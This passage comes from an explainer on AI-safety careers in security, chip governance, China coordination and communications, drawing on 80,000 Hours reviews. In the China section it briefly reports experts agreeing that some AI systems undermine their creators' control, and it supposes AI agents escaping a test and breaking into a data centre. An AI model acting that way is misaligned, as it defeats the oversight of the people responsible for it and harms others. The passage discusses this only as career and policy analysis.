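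Advice to newcomers has changed in the same direction. In 2020, 80,000 Hours suggested that engineers could learn security at a large technology company and move to an important project later. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky still thought people could start in junior security jobs, probably outside AI. But in its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours says the work suits people with security experience much better, because they can learn what they need about AI more easily than an AI specialist can learn security. It advises them to start applying straight away. Beginners can still specialise in one narrow subject or join a fellowship, but they have to bet that their skills will be needed by the time they have developed them.

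Which security problem they choose matters as well. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff argues in *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* that testing models for hacking ability and protecting critical infrastructure are important, but already relatively well supplied with money. The same post considers five problems more neglected:

- keeping models secret and free from tampering
- controlling who may use dangerous abilities
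- verifying what computing power is used for
- getting useful work from AI that might be untrustworthy
- catching AI systems that run without permission

### Why security isn't a key bottleneck

80,000 Hours says in its 2026 review that AI security is short of people "across the board", but the list of top career paths from the same month doesn't mark it as a key bottleneck or explain why not. The unfinished review can't explain the omission, because technical governance was also awaiting a review and had the label.

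Money may be part of the explanation. Frontier companies pay security staff very well, and they have a commercial reason to protect models that are very expensive to build. A rich company may ease a shortage by raising salaries and recruiting from banks and technology firms, but a small nonprofit that needs a chief operating officer can't do the same. This reasoning has limits, because a company will tend to spend only as much on security as a theft would cost it, and a stolen model could do far more damage to everyone else.

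The shortage is also concentrated among people a careers website can't easily produce. 80,000 Hours says demand is most acute in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and for the rare person who has deep security experience and understands machine learning. Persuading a thousand students to take up security would do little for a company that needs someone with ten years' experience of dealing with state hackers. The "top path" label might raise the hopes of more people than there are suitable jobs for, although the same could be said of grantmaking, which has that label.

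As with policy research, 80,000 Hours may also have counted part of the shortage under technical governance. Its security review covers the work of checking whether companies and countries keep to agreements about AI, such as tracking chips, building security features into them, and proving what a training run involved.

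## What can a specialist in AI chips do about AI risk?

80,000 Hours lists AI hardware as a separate path, even though security and technical governance specialists already do some work on tracking chips. One reason is that chips give governments some influence over who can build the most powerful models.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared data, algorithms, talent, trained models and chips as things a government could try to control, and thought chips were the most promising. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for almost nothing, and the US government tried and failed to restrict one, the RSA encryption method, in the 1970s. But two people can't use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it by unplugging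 it.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Officials can estimate how large a model the owner could train by counting the chips and looking up how fast each one is. Very few companies make them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the main type of AI chip. In 2020 TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A rule that binds these three companies affects almost everyone who wants to train a leading model.

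Someone can know where chips are without knowing what they are used for. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim explained that cloud companies usually know only how many chips a customer rented and for how long. He thought even this information would help, because multiplying chips by hours gives the rough size of a training run. He guessed that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 chips for months at a time.

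### From four ideas to a small field

In 2020, 80,000 Hours suggested four uses for hardware expertise: forecasting AI progress, advising governments on chip trade and manufacturing, helping AI projects prove how much computing power they were using, and meeting the hardware needs of safety-minded labs. It hadn't found any research that set out a strategy, so readers would have had to work out their own.

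A graduate student spent about 100 hours on this question and wrote *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?* in early 2021. The student at first thought that forecasters already had enough expert help, but a researcher who worked on hardware forecasts disagreed. The best public forecast used the sale price of chips and left out power, networking and buildings, and the researcher had found it difficult to get hardware experts' time.

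In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Before then, advisers on chip policy mostly studied proposals. Afterwards, officials had to decide which chips to cover, how to catch smugglers and what to do when companies found loopholes.

Erich Grunewald's 2023 review for 80,000 Hours still included forecasting, but the other three ideas had changed. Policy advice had grown into a field called compute governance, which included ways to limit access to chips and monitor their use. The 2020 list described AI projects volunteering proof of their computing power, whereas Grunewald also discussed monitoring schemes and security features built into the chips. Supplying safety-minded labs was no longer listed, and the closest replacement was safety work inside the chip industry.

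Grunewald estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 3 to 12 full-time people were forecasting AI progress through hardware with existential risk in mind, and another 10 to 20 were working on the rest of compute governance. He got these figures by asking around and counting the people he knew. Researchers told him they badly needed hardware expertise, but it was less clear whether they would still need it in five years.

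The three jobs below have become more important since the controls began. The numbers of positions are rough guesses, based mainly on how many organisations visibly do the work.

### Tracing smuggled chips

An analyst of chip smuggling tries to work out how restricted chips reach China and how many get there. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen, and examined who owned a $4.6 billion chip importer. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October US authorities arrested one man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers, using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

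The total is harder to estimate because Epoch AI relies mainly on indictments and journalism, which cover only detected smuggling. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman repeats an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, or 10% of the country's capacity for training AI. High-end estimates are near 40%. A perfect crackdown would barely slow Chinese developers if the true figure is 10%, but it would matter a lot if the figure is 40%.

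Investigating chip smuggling probably suits someone who can follow company records, shipping data and court documents, such as a sanctions investigator or a financial journalist. The analyst needs to know which chips matter and how companies buy them, but not how to design them. Reading Chinese would help. Epoch, C4ADS, IAPS and at least two other groups have published work on smuggling. If each employs one to three people on it, that makes 5 to 15 jobs, plus some in government.

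### Checking where a chip is

An engineer of on-chip verification builds ways for a chip to prove where it is or what it has been doing. The most developed method measures the delay in a signal. As Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a trusted "landmark" server sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

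maximum distance = speed of light × delay / 2

If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away, because light travels about 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. That rules out mainland China. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, which is far enough to be in Beijing, but it could also be in Malaysia with a slow connection. A slow reply therefore only gives inspectors a reason to investigate.

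A smuggler can't speed up the signal, but might steal the chip's secret key and have another machine answer for it. Heim warned that policymakers put too much trust in hardware, and wanted engineers to use existing security tools where possible instead of inventing new ones. The check also reveals little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests using signal delays as a first test and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspections by video are cheaper than visits but easier to fake.

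The industry has disagreed about whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the law, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. But at the end of November Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can report the chips' location. It's now hard to argue that tracking is impossible, though determined smugglers may still evade it.

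Cheap tracking is good for governments but doesn't create many jobs. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Spread over four years, that would pay for roughly one engineer. Chips that resist physical tampering would take much more work. So would Foster's next proposal, which Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) describes as requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting.

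Engineers usually need a degree in computer engineering to enter the chip industry, and Grunewald suggests considering a master's. Experience in hardware security or cryptography is especially useful. Start-ups and nonprofits together might have 10 to 30 jobs in these fields, though this is the least certain of the three guesses. Chip companies have more security jobs, but many of those have little to do with AI risk.

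### Writing export rules

A government adviser on export rules has to turn an aim such as "keep powerful chips from Chinese developers" into wording that companies can follow and can't easily evade. For example, Chinese companies could for years avoid US export controls by renting chips in other countries. A rule that the US Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026 targets this practice. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

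The drafters had to choose that number and think about how companies would respond. A Chinese company could, for example, rent 700 chips from each of ten data centres. The rule adds capacity together when data centres share computing resources or workloads, so the company would exceed the limit if it trained one model across all ten, but might not if it used each one separately. The drafters also had to decide whether the rule should apply to companies with a Chinese parent (it does) and whether it should exempt systems that recommend products and videos (it does, if the supplier files the right paperwork).

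In 2023 Grunewald wasn't sure that governments were ready to hire hardware experts directly. Knowledge of chips is still unusual enough in policy to give an applicant an advantage. The graduate student quotes Danny Hernandez, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI, as saying someone with a hardware background and a master's in public policy could quickly become one of the most credentialed people in the area. As with other US government jobs, citizenship and security clearance requirements rule many people out.

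Three parts of the government worked on the November rule: Commerce, the Treasury and the National Security Council. Two congressional committees have handled the bill on chip tracking, which would require Commerce to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments. If each of these eight bodies has two to five people who specialise in chips, there are 16 to 40 posts. The need may be greater. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* mentions a Senate finding that the bureau in charge of export controls lacked resources and depended on companies to comply voluntarily. But more applicants won't help an agency that lacks the budget to hire them.

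### Four years of changing policy

Export policy has changed direction several times since 2022.

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| January 2025 | It publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which extends licensing worldwide and covers model weights |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
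| January 2026 | President Trump approves sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip |
| November 2026 | Commerce repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and restricts remote access to chips |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill |

Anyone who spent 2024 preparing the AI Diffusion Rule worked on a rule that was repealed before anyone enforced it. The repeal also removed its control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Some of the knowledge will still have been useful for the November rule, which also depends on understanding foreign data centres. But an official who had specialised in the old rule's country tiers would have had to start again.

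The December bills go further than the November rule. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that one would bar companies for at least 18 months from selling China the generation of chips after the H200. Another would restrict equipment for making chips. The third, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require a way to track or monitor advanced chips sent abroad. None was law in early December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China by then.

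If the Chip Security Act passes, its effect will depend largely on how the Commerce Department carries it out. The version a House committee approved in March gave the department up to a year and let it choose between methods, including inspections and signal delays. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls only for "periodic" inspections. A smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. A chip specialist advising the department could fix that in the detailed rules without waiting for Congress.

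### What if models need fewer chips?

The main objection to building a career on chips is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations to train today. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years an equally capable model needs

10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ

The table applies this to the November rule, on the assumption that 750 H100s together do about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of their maximum speed. It leaves out other limits such as memory.

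| Case | Operations needed | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| In two years, if efficiency improves threefold a year | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 14 months |
| In two years, if efficiency improves sixfold a year | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 months |

Today a company that stayed just below the limit would need a decade to train this model, so the rule works, but in two years it might need only a few months. A law that applied to every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have the same problem, because developers could build an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. Governments could keep lowering their thresholds, but they would then have to monitor more and more companies, and eventually universities and hobbyists.

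Defenders of compute governance reply that the biggest developers benefit from better methods too. Heim said in the interview that the computing power used for training had been doubling every six months, or growing 16-fold in two years. If that continued, by the time a rival could match today's model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the leading developer would be using 1.6 × 10²⁷, about 144 times as many. A fixed threshold would still cover the leader's newest model.

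This reply works better for some dangers than for others. If the main worry is that the world's most capable model will escape human control, watching the few companies with the most chips is still a sensible plan. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous after a better one comes out, so chip controls only delay the day when many people can train one. Heim accepted that the main benefit of the controls would be extra time, and hoped that people would use it to build defences, perhaps with the help of the stronger models that large companies and governments would still have.

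### Who should train for this work

Short-lived controls are a particular problem for people starting from the beginning. A student who completes a four-year degree, a two-year master's and two years in industry will be ready in eight years. If efficiency improved threefold every year until then, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 1.5 × 10²², or 14 hours on those 750 chips. Nobody knows whether progress will continue at that rate, but the student is betting that it won't, or that controlling access to the very best models will still matter.

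The years in industry could also do harm. Someone who makes chips faster or cheaper helps developers train more powerful models sooner. Grunewald warns that people may find it hard to leave a high salary for a policy job, and he suggests saving more than usual. Compute governance can also backfire by raising tensions between countries or concentrating power in whoever controls the chips. Officials in Beijing, for example, may see the November rule as a reason to build their own chips faster, even if an American adviser sees it as a way to slow down reckless developers.

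80,000 Hours is very enthusiastic about people who already know AI hardware moving into policy, but isn't sure that beginners should choose this path unless they are especially keen or well suited to it. An engineer at a chip company can test whether policy work suits her before she resigns. She can offer to answer technical questions for people who are already writing the rules, and see whether they come back with more.

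## Should people worried about AI risk specialise in China?

China specialists learn how Chinese AI developers and their regulators think and work, so that they can join these groups or advise people who deal with them. In February 2018 Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse made the case for this career in 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*.

### Ten to twenty people, and no outreach

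Todd and Tse began by noting that few people in the West were learning about China, although it was central to preventing pandemics and nuclear war and had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2013, American colleges had about 61,000 students of Chinese, compared with 198,000 of French. Effective altruism organisations wanted advice on China but struggled to find anyone who understood both the country and how effective altruists choose problems.

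Todd and Tse guessed that up to 10 to 20 people should develop real expertise over the following few years. They set a high standard of at least three years spent studying the relevant topics or living in China. Their breakdown of ten specialists was four on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one on something else. That adds up to nine, so the estimate was clearly rough. They thought 30 or more people could reasonably try the path to produce those ten, so they must have expected most to end up elsewhere.

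The advisers also warned readers against trying to build a broad effective altruism movement in China. 80,000 Hours had made mistakes with its early outreach in Britain and the United States, and years later many people still thought it was mainly about earning to give. A mistake in China could be worse, because the government censors the media and is wary of independent groups that want change from below. If the government blacklisted an organisation, the damage would be nearly irreversible.

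Translation had already caused trouble. The first Chinese name for effective altruism implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk" differed by one character from the title of a computer game. Todd and Tse wanted a few strong relationships with Chinese experts instead, because the community lacked knowledge.

The warning applies less directly to AI safety, because a researcher who presents a paper on model testing in Shanghai isn't asking anyone to join a movement. But a foreigner who describes the risks clumsily to a Chinese official could still leave a bad first impression of the subject, which the next visitor would have to deal with.

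### From China in general to AI in China

The 2018 path was for people with an interest in China and a talent for humanities research. Todd and Tse told readers with strong quantitative skills that they would probably do better in technical research or AI strategy. The path that replaced it in 2022 covers only AI safety and governance, and several of its jobs require technical training, so it suits a smaller and different group of people.

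In its review of the newer path, 80,000 Hours argues that AI safety is a global public good. A country that slows down to test its models is the only one that loses time, while everyone benefits from the lower chance of disaster, so each country has a reason to do too little. Governments have overcome this kind of problem before, for example when they protected the ozone layer, but AI is harder because governments and companies expect large rewards for being first.

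The review is frank about the odds. A specialist has to be in the right place when the important decisions come up, and has to know which decision would be better. AI also has to be as consequential as it now seems. Finally, governments must be able to solve their coordination problems, but not so easily that they would have done it without help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of these four conditions has an even chance of being met and that they are independent. The chance of meeting all four is

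0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

80,000 Hours accepts that the median China specialist will probably have little impact. It still recommends the path because the impact could be very large if everything goes well, and because knowledge of China is useful in many other jobs.

Chinese interest in AI safety makes the effort look less hopeless. An older version of 80,000 Hours' review, *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, still online in April 2026, relied on an early 2020 survey of 49 Chinese AI researchers. In the survey, 71% thought concern about AI safety in China was moderate and 6% thought it was significant. Nearly all (96%) saw a need for international conventions. The current version points to institutions and rules instead. Since 2023, China has required security assessments from companies that offer generative AI. A 2025 government framework acknowledges that people could lose control of AI and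 that AI could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory publish research on the risks of very advanced systems.

This is better evidence than the survey because it shows what Chinese institutions have done as well as what a few dozen researchers thought. It doesn't show how thorough the assessments are or whether a company has ever delayed a model because of one. A Chinese speaker who has tested models would be well placed to find out.

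The evidence that the field is neglected is much weaker. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 100 people work full time on coordination between China and the West over AI. It guesses that under 1,000 people work on AI governance worldwide and that less than a tenth of them do this. It based the second guess on two organisations, where 3 of 60 staff worked on China in October 2021. 80,000 Hours has since rewritten much of the review but has not replaced this count. Even 50 people would be many more than the four AI specialists Todd and Tse asked for in their 2018 article, though few of the 50 may have the depth of knowledge the pair had in mind.

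### The jobs and who can get them

Analysts at Western think tanks study AI in China and explain it to officials. Experts from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown, have testified before a US commission on economic and security relations with China. An analyst who reads Chinese has an advantage. Jeff Ding, who writes a newsletter of translations called ChinAI, has pointed out that Chinese readers quickly get translations of Western coverage of AI, while English readers don't get the same for Chinese coverage.

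80,000 Hours thinks research groups that take a longer view, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, give staff more freedom to look for agreements that would benefit both countries. National security think tanks may face more pressure to help their own government stay ahead. But 80,000 Hours isn't sure the long-term groups have room for full-time China staff, so newcomers might have to start as contractors and propose their own projects.

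Technical researchers can work on safety inside China, at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba or in university laboratories. In the older review, 80,000 Hours hoped they would rise to senior positions and get their employers interested in safety. The organisation is now more cautious and says the work is useful if the company's leaders already care about the risks, because changing their minds from inside is hard. A researcher might also end up helping the company build powerful models faster.

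Advisers to the Chinese government mostly work at universities and think tanks, nearly all of which have official ties. One institute at Tsinghua University has a former vice minister of foreign affairs as its honorary dean, so its papers reach decision-makers more directly than most Western research does. Other advisers work with companies. DeepSeek, for example, has advertised a compliance job titled "AGI Legal Counsel".

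Specialists also take part in unofficial dialogues, where experts from both countries talk but cannot commit their governments to anything. At one in Shanghai in 2025, leading Chinese scientists and governance experts agreed that some existing AI systems can undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and tend to do so. An official who later wants to raise the subject can point out that respected people on both sides already agree. Think tanks lead some of these dialogues, so taking part is probably more often one of an analyst's duties than a separate job.

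The table shows what 80,000 Hours says about entry to each kind of work.

| Job | Language | Citizenship | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| China analyst at a Western think tank | Mandarin helps | Only a small fraction of posts need a security clearance, which in the US requires citizenship | International relations, China studies or security studies |
| Safety researcher in China | Strong Chinese | Rarely a formal requirement | A leading graduate school, published papers, work at a major AI or technology company |
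| Governance researcher in China | Strong Chinese | Chinese citizenship can be a big advantage | A top Chinese university, ideally with degrees in computing and public policy |
| Policy or compliance adviser at a Chinese company | Strong Chinese | Matters more if the job involves the government | Law and some technical knowledge for compliance jobs |
| Translator or publishing adviser | Both languages | Usually unimportant | Technical translation or contacts in publishing |

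The older text described the first two kinds of work in China as most suitable for people with Chinese citizenship or heritage. The current text no longer does, and it mentions a visa that China launched in October 2025 to attract foreign scientists and engineers. The visa should help foreigners in engineering more than those in policy research, because China's secrecy law makes it unlikely that anyone without Chinese citizenship could handle sensitive government information.

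Todd and Tse estimated that an English speaker starting from nothing could hold a conversation in Chinese after 6 to 18 months of full-time study, but would need several years to learn formal written Chinese. Someone who reads slowly can still do a coordination job where colleagues speak English, but not an analyst job that depends on noticing one changed phrase in a government document. Translation software is improving, and may make mediocre readers less useful before it replaces analysts who understand why a phrase changed.

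### Cooperation, rivalry and talk of a race

80,000 Hours argues for cooperation with China. A US law can't make a Chinese developer test its models. If a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, an agreement that leaves out China would leave much of the danger in place, and few people know both the US and Chinese systems well enough to help negotiate one that includes it. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's praise for talks with the US, although advancing AI and making it safe are different aims.

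Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, puts much more weight on rivalry. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying of the United States, "We must stay ahead." Bessent claims that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to keep building better models. A promise from Beijing wouldn't stop a criminal who already has a Chinese model, but a stronger American model might find the security weakness before the criminal does. Trump went further at a press conference, saying "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for super intelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI.

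The size of the American lead affects how much time there is for safety tests or a pause. A nine-month lead would leave time for a round of tests, but American developers couldn't stop for two years without being overtaken unless China stopped as well. Trump says the United States is leading "by a lot". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC that China is "probably many years behind", but he was talking about chips. Chinese developers can make up for some of that gap with more efficient training, so the gap between models could be much smaller. Both men also have a political reason to make the lead sound large.

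A large American lead also weakens the argument that regulation can't work without China. The most powerful models, and perhaps the most dangerous, would then be American, and Congress could regulate them without China's agreement. The usual objection is that China would catch up in the meantime. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. So an agreement with China might be most useful for removing an excuse not to regulate at home.

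Others, such as Miles Brundage in his 2017 guide, have worried that talk of beating rivals could help start an arms race. Such talk has been common on both sides. 80,000 Hours quotes a 2017 Chinese plan about seizing "the strategic initiative" and a 2021 US commission about the advantage of adopting AI first. It adds that companies may care less about being first than these documents imply, because one that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

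A small model shows how talk could cause a race that neither government wants. The scores below are invented, and each shows how good an outcome is for one government.

| | The other government holds back | The other government races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better when

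4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3

A government that puts p at 75% will hold back. If a year of speeches about winning lowers its estimate to 60%, it will race, even though only its belief about the other side has changed.

Now suppose that racing while the other government holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains lasting military dominance. Racing is then better whatever the other side does. The governments would need an agreement that they could check and that penalised cheating, since friendlier language or a better interpreter wouldn't help.

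Much of the dispute is about which of these situations the US and China are in. Trump's remark about winning fits the higher score, while people who fear talk of an AI race must think the lower score is closer to the truth, at least for now. They also have to explain why such talk would matter so much when China can see the American chip controls.

Specialists could help settle part of the debate over cooperation and rivalry with China by finding out what Chinese officials expect to gain from being first in AI. Even someone who wants to preserve an American lead needs people who can read Chinese research and estimate how large the lead is. The debate therefore affects which job a specialist should take more than whether anyone should become one. Someone who favours cooperation might join a research group that looks for possible agreements, while a specialist who favours rivalry might do better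 as an analyst in Washington.

### What the official talks have produced

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired it. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at their Washington summit to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gives 27 November as the date of the next round.

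ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected beforehand that the two sides would share good ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. When Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent instead announced that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement.

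That promise is hard to assess. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the promise doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on volny.centrum.cz, China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and didn't mention limits on military systems. The report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new promise is at least wider than the old one.

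The governments don't share a name for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Two months later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still called the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. In that piece, Gilad Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

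### Do official talks make another specialist more useful?

The talks have created work that hardly existed before. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese data centre, a US official would have to tell Beijing quickly that it was an accident, without explaining how to repeat the attack. Someone would need to have decided beforehand which incidents call for a warning, which Chinese office receives it and what evidence would make it believable. This work needs people who understand AI systems and both governments, and few do. Kitsch Liao, a China expert at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how an AI mistake could start or worsen a war are still scarce. An outside researcher could write some of these without taking part in the talks.

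On the other hand, officials who talk to each other directly have less need for outsiders to carry messages. Unofficial dialogues help relations most when governments aren't speaking, and become more of a supplement once they are. An outsider who says the wrong thing can also do more damage while governments are negotiating. 80,000 Hours already advises people on this path not to act alone, even when they think it would be justified, and that advice now matters more.

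Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, an economic official who knows a little about AI may have more influence over it than a safety expert who has never worked on trade. If a tariff dispute ends the trade talks, the AI dialogue could end with them. The unofficial contacts would then become valuable again, if somebody had kept them going.

The talks probably make people who already have the skills more valuable, especially those who could help turn vague promises about testing and incidents into procedures. The talks are a much weaker reason for a beginner to start learning Chinese. By Todd and Tse's standard, a beginner would need at least three years, and nobody knows whether the dialogue will last that long. If it does, the governments may have built up their own experts by then.

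More Americans may also get to know China. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets U.S. representatives attending political dialogue* (2026) mentions a Chinese invitation for 100,000 young Americans to visit and study over five years. If one in a thousand of them later worked on AI policy, that would be 100 people, about the same as 80,000 Hours' upper estimate for the whole field of coordination in 2021. Most would know far less about China than a specialist, though, and would learn little formal Chinese on a short exchange.

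### The personal costs

A specialist needs close knowledge of China, and the usual ways of getting it can make governments suspicious. Todd and Tse thought a general understanding of the language and culture would probably take at least a year in the country. But Helen Toner of CSET has suggested a long stay in China, or close, continuing contact with Chinese citizens, could make it harder to get an American security clearance. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit might rule someone out of some Western government jobs.

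American policy on time spent in China is inconsistent. Living there can make a security clearance harder to get, yet the Boren Awards, which pay for students to learn languages and cultures that the federal government needs, list China as a preferred place to study. Years in China needn't rule out a government career. Matthew Pottinger reported from Beijing for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* between 1998 and 2005, and became deputy national security adviser in 2019. But he had left Beijing 14 years before that appointment, so his case is a weak guide for someone who wants a clearance next year. 80,000 Hours also expects people who worked for foreign newspapers to have less trouble than those who worked for organisations tied to the Chinese government.

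The choice of employer can affect later career options. The United States restricts trade with Huawei, SenseTime, Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, although the academy is one of the Chinese organisations most active in promoting cooperation on AI safety. Someone who does excellent safety work at the academy might later struggle to get a US security clearance or join a sensitive project with American partners.

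China creates obstacles as well. In March 2021 it sanctioned European researchers and institutions, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country. The sanctions barred them from travelling to China or doing business there, which is a serious problem for a China analyst. China also bars foreign nonprofits from raising money in the country, so a Western group that wants to support safety work there must bring its funding from abroad. It must also keep the trust of officials who are wary of it.

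People of Chinese origin face more of these risks than anyone else. Since September 2020, Britain has required students from China and some other countries to pass security vetting before taking postgraduate courses in AI. In early 2025, the law firm Nixon Peabody noticed a sharp increase in US investigations of researchers with ties to China. Chinese citizens who study abroad for more than six months may also become ineligible for some public-sector jobs at home, including some police posts.

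A candidate who speaks both languages and has friends in both countries might be exactly the person the field needs. An adviser who tells her that her background makes her an excellent fit should tell her about the drawbacks in the same conversation. Many of the jobs that improve coordination don't require a particular citizenship, and she could do some of them at a university or research group without applying for a clearance.

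Other people can delay the choices that are hardest to reverse. Todd and Tse suggest that anyone who is unsure should study in China for a month, but an American who might want a government job should ask the people who would hire her before booking even that trip. She can learn the language and study Chinese AI policy at home first. She can still move to Beijing later if she decides against government, but she can't undo years spent there if she later decides she wants a government job.

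## When is communications work worth choosing over research or policy?

Communications work is meant to get excellent safety papers read by officials who might otherwise never see them. 80,000 Hours encourages this work more than it used to, but it's often hard to tell when someone has succeeded at it.

### Four kinds of work

| Work | Main audience | Typical employer | How it could reduce risk |
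|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Readers of a news outlet, including officials | Newspapers, magazines, nonprofit newsrooms | Reveals what companies and governments are doing, so that others press them to change |
| Public thought leadership | Educated readers and listeners | Often a university | Makes an unfamiliar idea respectable |
| Advocacy | Lawmakers, their staff and AI companies | Campaign groups such as Encode AI | Gets a particular person to make a particular decision |
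| Video and other mass media | The general public | Channels that live on donations or advertising | Introduces AI risk to people who would never read a report |

*The case for journalism on AI*, by an employee of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, gives a good example of the first kind. After Vox investigated OpenAI's questionable non-disclosure agreements, the company promptly changed them. As an example of thought leadership, 80,000 Hours' *Journalism* mentions Zeynep Tufekci, who argued for masks in *The New York Times* in March 2020, when public health experts were advising against them. An official at the US health agency later called her criticism the "tipping point" in its change of policy, though she may have sped up the change by only a few weeks.

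Advocates try to influence decisions more directly. When OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit company, Encode AI and a legal nonprofit briefed the attorneys general of California and Delaware on what the public could lose. The attorneys general eventually imposed several legal controls. Video makers work furthest from any decision. 80,000 Hours began its video channel, AI in Context, with a story about the near future because it thought viewers who didn't yet trust it would be more willing to watch a story than an argument. One commenter had the opposite intuition, that specific predictions require more trust.

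### The caution of 2020

In 2020, one of 80,000 Hours' two reasons for not recommending public communication widely was competition. It thought becoming an influential public intellectual was probably even harder than becoming a successful academic, because public intellectuals often need some academic success as well as excellent communication skills and years of building a profile.

The second reason was that communications work can do harm. A columnist who makes AI risk sound silly can make officials less willing to listen to anyone else who raises it, while a theorist who publishes a useless theorem wastes a few colleagues' time. 80,000 Hours worried about both people who promote mistaken ideas and people who put others off good ones. Its journalism review gives an example from another cause. Some supporters of freer immigration publicly defended "open borders", and their opponents now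 use the phrase as an insult.

### What changed after 2023

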